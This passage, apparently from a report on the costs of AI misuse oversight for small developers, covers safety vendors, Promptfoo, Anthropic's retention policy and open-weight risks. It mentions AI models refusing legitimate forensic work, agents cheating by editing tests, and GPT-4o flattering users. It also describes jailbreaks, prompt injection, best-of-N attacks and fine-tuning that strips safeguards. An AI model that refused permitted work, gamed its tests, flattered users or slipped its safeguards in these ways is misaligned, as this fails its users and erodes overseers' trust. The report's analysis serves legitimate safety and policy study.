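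The software doesn't come with knowledge of new threats either. Bluesky could use Osprey to stop the T-shirt sellers because its staff had already noticed them and worked out which websites they used. A new platform can copy the form of the rule, but it has to find its own spammers. In AI oversight terms, ROOST has made part of detection cheap, but developers would still have to pay people to investigate.

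A small platform may not know which detection tools are accurate. In November 2026 ROOST announced independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, to measure how well different tools find images of child abuse and produce a guide for choosing between them. The results could be especially valuable to small companies, because large companies can afford to run their own comparisons.

### Why large firms pay for small firms' tools

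If high oversight costs protected large firms from competition, those firms would have a reason to leave the costs high. It therefore seems odd at first for Google or Discord to pay for software that helps smaller rivals.

One explanation for the partners' support of ROOST is that they save money too. They have agreed to use its tools and contribute improvements to the code, so each can benefit from work that the others pay for. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that the company had to build things that Snap, Reddit and others had already built. A common tool could spare Discord's engineers some of that duplicated work. As with shared threat information, better defences at small platforms also help the large ones.

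The funders may also hope to influence regulation. A law is easier to accept, and to defend against the charge that it harms small firms, if those firms can download much of what they need to comply. A company that expects safety duties might also prefer ones that fit the tools it already uses. These motives are speculative, but they would make the funding consistent with self-interest even if the company didn't care about small platforms.

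The money is also small by the standards of the companies involved. ROOST's initial funding, which came from several of them, was little more than a quarter of what Google says it spent on Content ID alone.

Dependence on that money affects the code's future more than the existing code. Anyone who has a copy of Osprey can keep using and changing it if ROOST closes. Smyte's customers could not do this when Twitter ended the service. By contrast, Notion, a Cove customer, could continue using the product after Cove became Coop.

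But safety software needs constant maintenance. The clearing house may change its reporting form, an attacker may find a security flaw, and abusers will learn to avoid old rules. ROOST warns in its plans that some advanced features depend on continued funding and a larger team. If the funders withdrew, Discord could maintain Osprey for itself, but Kyodo would find it much harder to maintain Coop.

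Funders can also affect which tools exist. ROOST began with child safety and basic infrastructure, which small platforms need and few companies would oppose. Its partners include foundations as well as technology companies, and the journalist Maria Ressa sits on its board, so the companies don't have sole control. Still, its supporters have little reason to pay for a tool that would threaten their own business. Google helps fund a free review console, but YouTube has not shared the system that lets copyright owners earn money from other people's videos.

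## Can a small developer rely on safety tools from vendors?

A small developer that pays for safety tools can expect maintenance and support, because the vendor loses income if its product stops working. A free project like ROOST may not be able to promise the same, since donors can stop funding it without losing anything. But a developer that relies on a vendor risks another company buying that vendor and changing or closing the service.

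### What vendors sell

Many vendors sell filters, which check each request before it reaches a model and each answer before it reaches the user. A filter may look for harmful content or for attacks on the model, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's request worded to make the model ignore its safeguards. Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. Other vendors sell automated testing (red teaming), which tries large numbers of such attacks on a product before its release.

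Developers can also hire reviewers through outsourcing companies, as social networks have long done, and buy reports from threat intelligence firms on who is misusing AI and how.

ActiveFence, an Israeli company that began in trust and safety and is renaming itself Alice, sells several of these services: filters, red teaming and detection of threats such as fraud and child abuse material. Prompt Security's continually updated directory, *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), lists ActiveFence's clients as including Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models that is much smaller than OpenAI.

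A vendor with many clients might also ease the pooling problem. If it learns to recognise a new attack on one developer, it can protect the others without letting competitors read each other's conversations. The clients would have to let the vendor reuse what it learns, though, and their business customers might object.

By late 2026, Prompt Security, itself a vendor, had counted 466 companies selling security for AI, with about $14.9 billion in disclosed funding. About half offered filters or similar controls. In October, Prompt Security counted 94 that offered red teaming. About a third of the companies it lists are older security firms that have moved into AI.

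These numbers also overstate how many options a small developer has, because much of the market is for businesses that use AI. Those products keep employees from pasting secrets into a chatbot, for example, or keep a hidden instruction from making an AI assistant leak data. A model developer also needs to know whether a customer is planning an attack or designing a pathogen, and a filter for leaked data won't detect that.

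### Promptfoo's new owner

Promptfoo is a widely used tool for testing products built with language models. Its creator, Ian Webster, led the team at Discord that built such products, and he found that ordinary security scanners couldn't detect many of the ways they failed, such as a chatbot promising a customer something it had no authority to give. He wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends and released it as open source, so anyone could use and change the code. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024.

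The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes how Promptfoo tests an application. The tool sends attacks through the same chat window or software connection that a customer would use. When an attack succeeds, it records the attack, analyses why it worked and tries a more refined version. The tests can reveal, for example, that a customer service bot will give out the contents of a database or that a homework tutor will offer political opinions.

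Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo and 130,000 were using it each month, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. The company had 23 staff. Far fewer companies paid for the tool, with just over 30 of the Fortune 500 running the paid version in July 2025. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites a reported valuation of $86 million after that month's funding round.

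OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Frontier's customers could then test their agents with automated attacks during development and keep records of the tests for compliance. OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo added that the tool would still support other companies' models and that existing customers would keep their service.

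OpenAI appears to have kept these promises so far. In April, Promptfoo's project page still offered the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell copies of it. In August, Promptfoo's price list, *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, still included a free edition with 10,000 red-teaming probes a month, each a single request to the system under test. A developer would need 20 months of free probes to match the number of attempts people had made to break Anthropic's classifiers, about 198,000. Promptfoo negotiates the price of its larger editions with each customer.

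In June OpenAI began winding down Evals, its own tool for testing prompts and models on its platform, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled existing tests to become read-only on 31 October and the tool to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI now has more reason to maintain Promptfoo because it has sent its own customers there, but developers have one supplier to choose from instead of two.

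### When the tester belongs to a rival

A red-teaming report lists the weaknesses of a product that may not be on sale yet, so a developer would not normally show it to a competitor. How much Promptfoo's owner could see depends on how the developer sets up the tool.

According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, Promptfoo's servers generate the attacks and grade the results if users haven't connected their own account with an AI provider. The servers receive a description of the application, the prompts and the application's answers, but no model weights or training data. Users can keep most of this information from Promptfoo by connecting an account with a provider such as Anthropic.

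However, some tests depend on Promptfoo's servers. These include the tests for harmful content and bias, and several of the more advanced jailbreaks, which a developer of a new model would particularly want. A developer that can afford it can keep everything in-house by buying the edition that runs entirely on its own computers.

The same arrangement limits the value of the open code. If OpenAI closed the servers, anyone could keep using and developing the published software, but they would have to replace the missing tests. Large companies could probably manage that, but a developer that chose a ready-made tool because it had no safety engineers to build one would probably struggle to.

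Customers would find a change in priorities harder to notice than a closure. Promptfoo's staff now work for a company that wants Frontier to succeed, so they may develop tests for Frontier's agents before tests that matter mainly to small model developers. A developer whose tool lacks the latest attacks would get a report showing no problems and might wrongly conclude that its model can withstand them.

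These are risks, not reported abuses, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to avoid them. Many businesses use models from several companies, and a testing tool that worked only with OpenAI's would be less useful to them. Developers can also use dozens of other red-teaming vendors, so OpenAI would gain little by raising Promptfoo's price.

### Half an hour's notice

Smyte's customers fared much worse. Smyte sold software that detected spam, fraud and abuse. *Twitter Acquires Anti-Abuse Startup Smyte to Curb Hate on Its Platform* (Rodriguez, 2018) reported Twitter's purchase of the company on 21 June. As described earlier, Discord then had to build its own system.

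Reporting from that week confirms that customers lost the service almost immediately. 9to5Mac (2018) quoted Laurie Voss, a co-founder of the JavaScript package registry npm. Voss wrote that npm learned of the takeover at 6 a.m. and that Smyte's service stopped working 30 minutes later. Because npm's systems relied on Smyte, people could no longer publish packages or register accounts. Other customers included GoFundMe, Indiegogo, Meetup and Zendesk, and some had multi-year contracts.

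Mike Montano, Twitter's vice president of engineering, explained the hurry in an email that Shnidman quotes in *Smyte Leaves Customers in the Lurch*. He wrote that Twitter had examined Smyte's business before buying it and decided it could not keep collecting data from Smyte's customers while meeting its own standards. Many commentators guessed that Smyte did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which had taken effect four weeks earlier. Twitter did not confirm this, but it admitted that it could have notified customers better, according to The Daily Swig's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning*.

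Smyte's customers had alternatives. Twitter phoned some of them to suggest other providers, and a competitor, Sift Science, advertised to them directly. But they needed time to switch, and a few months' notice would have prevented most of the damage.

OpenAI gave Evals customers almost six months' notice. It also promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Twitter's explanation for closing Smyte would fit that exception.

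Twitter wanted Smyte's staff and technology for its own platform and had no plans to sell moderation to other companies, whereas OpenAI wants to sell Promptfoo's testing to businesses, many of which already use it. A small developer should therefore worry most when a buyer wants a vendor's engineers more than its customers.

### Security companies are the main buyers

Takeovers of AI security startups have become common, but AI developers have made few of them. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases in the roughly 18 months to autumn 2025, worth about $2.5 billion in total. All eight buyers sell security or networking products. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $650 million by Forrester's figure, and Check Point bought Lakera, which makes filters for language models, for about $300 million. SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, the company behind the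 directory.

The pattern continued in 2026. *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026) describes seven deals announced by early May. OpenAI, the only AI developer among the buyers, made one, and Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Check Point made the other six. Infosecurity (2026) reports a partial exception in March, when Databricks, a data company that has trained its own language models, bought two startups to support a product for analysing security records.

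Prompt Security counts 13 takeovers across the market in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The increase may partly reflect a more complete directory, which grew from 294 companies in June to 466 a few months later. According to Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology*, the directory includes companies after a takeover because their products are still on the market. The count might therefore miss startups whose buyers closed the product, as Twitter did with Smyte.

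A security company that acquires an AI safety tool has little reason to deny it to a small AI developer, since the two don't compete. But the developer may still lose out if the company stops selling the tool separately. Forrester expects acquirers to build these tools into their existing security suites, which would suit a bank that already owns the suite but not a ten-person developer that only wants a filter. It advises customers to ask whether AI security will be bundled or sold separately, and to get clear terms on support and price.

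So far, more new vendors have appeared than larger firms have bought. Prompt Security's directory includes 113 vendors founded in 2025, compared with 13 takeovers that year. Some people also leave acquired companies for competitors. CRN's *10 Hot AI Security Startups To Know In 2025* (2025) reports that three Protect AI executives took similar jobs at another startup, Noma Security, within months of Protect AI's sale to Palo Alto Networks. However, many of the new vendors are tiny, and some will fail without being bought.

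### Why regulation can favour the largest vendors

A market can also become concentrated without takeovers when customers move to the same few vendors. Websites provide evidence that regulation can cause this. They use outside vendors for advertising, audience measurement and many other functions, and the GDPR imposed stricter rules on personal data on both websites and their vendors, with large fines for violations.

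In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 of the world's top websites before and after enforcement of the GDPR began in May 2018. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU residents had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors than others, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent.

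A market can become more concentrated even if its largest company shrinks. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. In a hypothetical market where one large vendor has 60 customers and four small ones have 10 each, the index is 0.40. If every vendor loses three customers, total use falls by 15 per cent, as it did after the GDPR. The large vendor then has 57 of the remaining 85 customers, and the index rises by about 19 per cent, to 0.48.

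In the real market, the increase in concentration came mostly from vendors that handle personal data, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Requests for users' consent did not explain the increase. The overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

A regulated buyer might prefer a large vendor for several reasons. Checking a vendor's legal compliance takes time, so a buyer saves money by using fewer vendors and dropping the least useful ones. A large vendor usually has lawyers who can answer a regulator's questions and enough money to pay compensation if it causes a breach. It is also less likely to go out of business. If something goes wrong, a manager can more easily defend choosing the market leader than choosing a startup, even if the startup's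 product was better.

Small AI developers would probably respond to oversight duties somewhat differently from how websites respond to a privacy law. A website can comply by removing a vendor, but a developer with a new duty to monitor misuse may have to add one. Total demand for safety vendors should therefore rise, and small vendors could gain customers even while losing market share. The preference for well-known vendors is more likely to carry over, especially if regulators look closely at how developers choose their suppliers. Since advertising was the exception to the recovery, the effect might last as long as that scrutiny does.

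Relying on vendors for safety tools could be a problem for small developers if the best-known vendors are also their competitors. OpenAI owns Promptfoo and gives away gpt-oss-safeguard, and Anthropic launched a tool in February 2026 that scans software for security flaws. A small developer might find it easier to satisfy a regulator with one of these companies' tools than with an unknown startup's, and so become more dependent on a larger rival.

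### What makes a vendor dependable

The number of vendors matters only if customers can switch between them. A developer could test a second vendor's filter on a small share of its traffic and keep the connection ready in case it needs to switch. This adds to its costs, but requests that one filter blocks and the other allows may reveal mistakes in either.

Switching also requires portable data. When Evals was closing, cboisen complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Deprecation notice*, that the export button seemed to produce only a file of past results. A results file doesn't contain everything needed to rerun the tests, such as the prompts, test cases and grading rules. OpenAI (2026) published a guide to rebuilding the tests by hand in Promptfoo, which keeps them in a configuration file that the user owns. The guide warns that scores may differ between the two systems and advises users to check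 any rebuilt grader before relying on it.

A small developer can avoid much of this trouble by keeping its own copies of its policies, test cases and past decisions from the start. For misuse monitoring, the record of which accounts the developer investigated and why may be more valuable than the software. If the record is only on the vendor's servers, the developer could lose it along with the service.

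Open code gives the best protection if a vendor suddenly closes, provided the developer can run all of it. If Promptfoo's servers shut down, for example, its users would keep a working tool but lose some of the tests. Before relying on a product, a developer can disconnect it from the vendor's servers and see what still works.

A developer also has to decide in advance what its product will do if a hosted filter stops responding. The product can refuse all requests, as npm in effect did with new packages and accounts, or let them through unchecked. A few unfiltered hours may be acceptable for a chatbot that helps with spelling, but the developer of a model that can help design viruses should probably stop the service or switch to a simpler filter on its own computers.

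Contracts can cover some of the remaining risks. A developer can ask for six months' notice of closure, a right to leave if the vendor is sold, the return of its data in a usable form, and a ban on sharing test results with the vendor's parent company. But these terms may not keep a service running. Smyte's customers had multi-year contracts and still lost the service. A developer in that position may be compensated later, but it needs a replacement filter immediately.

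Small customers often have to accept a vendor's standard terms. They may get better terms by negotiating together, since a vendor that would ignore one developer with $60 million in revenue may listen to twenty of them.

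## Do customers reward stricter oversight?

A developer can recover some of the cost of oversight if customers prefer a supplier that does it well. A bank might choose the company that is best at spotting stolen passwords, and a security firm might pay for a hacking model that a developer with weaker oversight would consider too risky to sell. This would add to the advantage of large developers, which already spend a smaller share of their revenue on oversight. But customers also have reasons to dislike oversight, since it can lead a model to refuse their requests or a developer to store their conversations.

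### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic is a useful case because it presents itself as careful and has published detailed accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose on its cover as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't easily force Anthropic to spend less on safety, but customers can still stop buying from it.

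So far, few seem to have done so. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

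These customers may have chosen Claude for its ability to write code and merely tolerated the oversight. Anthropic's valuation is just as hard to interpret. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a premium valuation would indicate that the market prefers safety to speed. Investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI's $852 billion. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $10 billion to $47 billion in about a year, and that growth alone could explain the valuation.

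Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions could cost it money, warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are.

Customers that Anthropic believed had broken its usage policies or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate is not a forecast of lost sales, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic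 Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) points out, and a customer who breaks a commercial term isn't necessarily dangerous.

Even so, turning customers away can cost as much as monitoring them. If the developer in the earlier example lost 5 per cent of its $60 million revenue by enforcing its rules, it would lose $3 million a year, as much as the vendor charged. It would save the computing power those customers used, but it might still hesitate. Banning one customer that spends $1 million a year would reduce its revenue by 1.7 per cent, whereas Anthropic would barely notice the loss. A large developer can therefore afford to be stricter with any one customer.

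### One model, two products

Oversight can also let a developer sell something it would otherwise have to withhold. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cyber security and biology. If a Fable user asks about a restricted subject, the safeguards can block the request and pass it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

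Anyone could buy Fable at its launch, but Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. The first users were the US government, approved biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, in which companies test Anthropic's most advanced models against their own systems. When Anthropic introduced version 5.2 of both models in November 2026, organisations in cyber security and biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

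OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Security professionals who verify their identity face fewer restrictions when they use its models for defensive work.

The value of such a programme depends on how many customers need the restricted abilities. Suppose a team to screen applicants costs at least $2 million a year, approved customers add 5 per cent to a developer's revenue, and half of that added revenue goes on computing power. The $60 million developer would gain $3 million in revenue, keep $1.5 million after computing costs, and lose at least $500,000 a year on the programme. The $6 billion developer would gain $300 million and keep $150 million, so even with a $20 million screening team it would make $130 million a year.

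Tiered access probably favours large developers, but only where a model is dangerous enough to need it. A developer with a weaker model can offer everyone the same product. A small developer might also specialise, for example by selling a biology model only to laboratories it has visited. It would have to screen every customer, but it would not need a public version or the safeguards for one.

Without a trusted tier, strict safeguards can turn away people who are trying to prevent harm. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models reportedly refused to help with the forensic work, and an open-weight model did it instead. Investigators have to read malicious code and work out what it does, so their questions may look much like an attacker's to a safety classifier that has only the text to go on.

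When a breach occurs, a company that already has trusted access can begin work at once, but one that has never needed it must either wait for approval or find a model with fewer safeguards. For urgent defensive work, an open-weight model may be more useful than a more capable model that refuses to help. Commercial developers could win back some of this business by approving likely defenders in advance. They would have to identify them first, but a developer with thousands of business customers already knows many of them.

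### Who keeps the conversations?

Data storage provides the clearest evidence that customers will resist oversight. Anthropic's 30-day storage policy for Mythos-class models, which include Fable, took effect on 9 June 2026. It affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Forrester noted that the policy overrode those agreements. Nothing changed for ordinary consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

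Anthropic gave best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that stored data can reveal. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. The series is easy to recognise even though any single attempt may look unimportant.

Anthropic also restricted its staff, who could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used software that prevented copying and recorded each access in a log they could not alter.

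Despite these protections, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the policy, according to a headline that accompanies TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. Microsoft also sells Claude through its cloud, so unfamiliarity with Anthropic can't explain its objection.

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its policy of requiring data logs would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted that passage a week later, when OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced that it would not adopt the same policy.

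OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for signs of misuse across related conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks what security tools can detect. The customer can store the data on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. The system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning but not the conversation behind it.

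On 1 September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the arrangement described earlier in which customers store their conversations and review the warnings. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company referring to customer feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

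Pressure from customers changed an important safeguard in less than three months. Until the new system was ready for them, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, so by its own argument its monitoring of those customers was weaker in the meantime.

But the final arrangement is only partly a retreat, because banks had asked for someone to watch for misuse, provided they could keep the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, as saying that splitting the work this way lets the bank's teams use frontier models safely while meeting its obligations. Another customer told Anthropic that the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts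 of its business where it previously could not. Anthropic chose these quotations to promote its product, but the customers had also helped design it.

The customers had a direct reason to help, because the system looks for stolen or leaked credentials and a bank wants to know if a thief is using its account. A bank gains much less when monitoring stops a stranger from designing a pathogen, although the public gains a great deal. Customers will therefore probably pay for oversight that protects them, but pay little for oversight that mainly protects other people.

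Customer-held storage also has a weakness, because it relies on the customer's own staff to do the review. This works well if an outsider has broken into the account, but less well if the customer is misusing it or has too few staff to follow up.

For small developers, the change has mixed effects. Anthropic had help from the three largest cloud providers as well as its customers, and it does not charge for the product. A small developer would struggle to arrange meetings with a single large bank's security team, let alone with every systemically important bank in the United States. But the banks told Anthropic that trusting another company with their data takes a lot of work, because they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. A small developer that never holds the data could avoid some of that paperwork, which might otherwise lose it the sale.

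### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

If customers disliked data retention enough to leave, the effect should appear in Anthropic's sales. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 144 per cent in the second. A company's growth rate naturally falls as it gets bigger, but the dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

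The timing fits, because the third quarter was the first full quarter with the new policy. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions several other possible causes: people disliked some of Anthropic's recent Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may be lower in the summer. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses Fable's data retention problems in the prospectus, but that is only one item on a fairly long list.

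Price also mattered. Anthropic said that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or about 3.5 per cent of third-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have been responsible. Some buyers may have wanted both a cheaper model and less monitoring, and the totals don't show which mattered more to them.

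Anthropic could separate these causes with its own records. The retention policy changed nothing for businesses that had never had a zero-retention agreement, so they can serve as a comparison group, like the counties outside drug-trafficking areas in the study of banks. If spending on Fable grew by 30 per cent among businesses that lost zero retention and by 50 per cent among similar businesses that never had it, the policy was probably the reason for most of the 20-point gap, because a better rival model or a slow summer should affect both groups. In that case, the gap should have narrowed after 1 September, when eligible customers got zero retention back.

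To measure how much buyers value stricter oversight, researchers could ask them to choose between hypothetical offers, such as a model with strong misuse monitoring at $12 per million tokens and an otherwise identical model without it at $10. By varying the price and the model's ability, they could estimate how much more buyers would pay, or how much ability they would give up, for better monitoring. This would be more useful than asking buyers whether safety is important, because hardly anyone would say no. Buyers might still choose differently when spending real money.

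### When the government objects

Governments are large customers, and they can punish a developer in ways other customers can't. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

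SAN reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for refusing. A federal district court largely agreed with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

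*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Other customers might delay purchases, look elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Any such losses were too small to stop Anthropic's growth, since its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Some buyers may even have admired the refusal. But a small developer that depended on government contracts might have had to give in.

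The dispute is about limits on use, which a developer can write into a contract without much oversight capacity. Customers do not all want the same thing from "safety". The dispute shows that a powerful buyer may want fewer restrictions, while a bank may demand more control over data before it buys.

In the summer of 2026 the government also used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, against Anthropic. According to TechRadar headlines, Anthropic blocked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under government orders and later restored Fable after what it called "a misunderstanding". The interruption happened even though Anthropic had screened its Mythos users. A company with other models to sell can survive such an interruption more easily than a small developer with a single product.

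### Can buyers tell who is careful?

Customers can reward good oversight only if they can recognise it, and its drawbacks are much easier to see than its benefits. They notice at once when a model refuses a request or a developer wants to store their data, but they will probably never hear about an attack that the developer's investigators prevented.

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars, where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose careful monitoring costs a developer $6 per customer each month and is worth $10 to the customer. If customers can tell which developers do it, a careful developer can charge up to $10 more and gain as much as $4. If they can't, and half of developers are careful, a customer should pay at most $5 extra for a developer picked at random, so a careful developer loses at least $1 per customer. If some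 careful developers then stop monitoring, customers will pay even less, and more developers will stop.

Public tests could help with this problem. An independent tester could give several companies' AI agents the same tasks and publish how often each agent cheated, for example by editing the tests its program was supposed to pass instead of fixing the program.

A buyer could put a price on differences in how often agents cheat. As a hypothetical example, suppose agent A cheats in 1 per cent of test runs, agent B in 4 per cent and agent C in 60 per cent, and each case costs $20 to find and correct. If the agents cheated as often at work, cheating would add an average of 20 cents to the cost of a task with A, 80 cents with B and $12 with C. The buyer should then be willing to pay up to 60 cents more per task for A than for B, if the two are otherwise equally good. Real work probably prompts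 less cheating than scenarios written to catch it, so the true difference is likely to be smaller.

Such a comparison could also show whether a developer's size predicts how its models behave. If two models from the same large company had very different cheating rates, buyers would learn little from the company's size. A small developer that did well could use the result to reassure buyers who had never heard of it, even without a large sales team.

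But buyers shouldn't read too much into any such ranking. A set of test scenarios can't cover everything an agent might do, and developers may learn to train their models for a well-known test. More importantly, the ranking covers only cheating, a fault that hurts the buyer. A developer with no investigators could come top, because cheating rates don't measure whether it would notice a customer planning an attack or how quickly it would respond.

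Buyers can look for other evidence, such as the test records OpenAI planned to offer through Promptfoo. An outside audit could give them evidence about misuse monitoring itself, if they trusted the auditor.

Insurers could also do some of the checking, since an insurer that expected to pay for accidents would have a reason to charge careless developers more. This may not work for the worst accidents. Anthropic warned its investors that a catastrophe involving AI could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Premiums would then reflect ordinary losses much better than the rare disasters that many safeguards exist to prevent.

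## What happens to developers who publish their model weights?

A business that dislikes a developer's monitoring can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The model's developer can't see the business's requests, so it can't do most of the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic do after a release.

### After the download

A developer that publishes its model weights can't monitor or correct other people's copies, because the files run without any contact with the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version for everyone. It could not do that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could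 publish a better version, but each user would have to choose to install it. Taking the files off public websites would make the model harder to find but wouldn't affect existing copies.

Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests or teach it new skills. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this expensive.

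These limits apply to developers of any size. Even Meta, with its large revenue, cannot recall a copy of Llama once someone has downloaded it.

### What the developer still controls

A developer testing an open-weight model before release has to consider what the model could do after someone has altered it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that even these copies were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company already considered safe enough to sell. However, the developer has to base a permanent decision on the attacks it knows about at the time, while attackers can try new methods for years after release.

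A developer can reduce that risk by releasing the model in stages. It first offers the model only through its own service, watches how people use it and publishes the weights later. This lets the developer learn from some real misuse before publishing the weights, although someone planning an attack may wait for them.

Another option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance (2025)* tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than earlier studies had tried. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the dangerous knowledge back, though it weakened some other safeguards. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, so a small developer could do it, but it removed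 many harmless documents.

Filtering has limits too. A model that hasn't memorised a dangerous fact can still use it if the user supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Casper and colleagues report that filtering did not work for gpt-oss, and conclude that it works better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies such as toxicity. In hacking, it may be impossible to remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need.

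Licence terms are easy to write but hard to enforce, because the developer seldom learns who has broken them. They have most effect on large companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. Many developers don't use them to restrict harmful uses. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-4.5 that July. Moonshot added a condition to Kimi K2's licence, but it only required very successful products to display the model's name.

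A developer that publishes its weights can still fully monitor its own hosted service. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all run one, and Chinese law requires services offered to the public in China to deal with illegal content. These companies therefore already have some oversight staff and software, but they can't use them to check what someone in another country does with a downloaded copy.

### How an open classifier reads a policy

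A developer can also publish a safety classifier for other companies to run alongside its model. Older classifiers sorted content into fixed categories. Several newer ones let the operator write the policy, so a security company and a mental health charity can use the same classifier with different rules.

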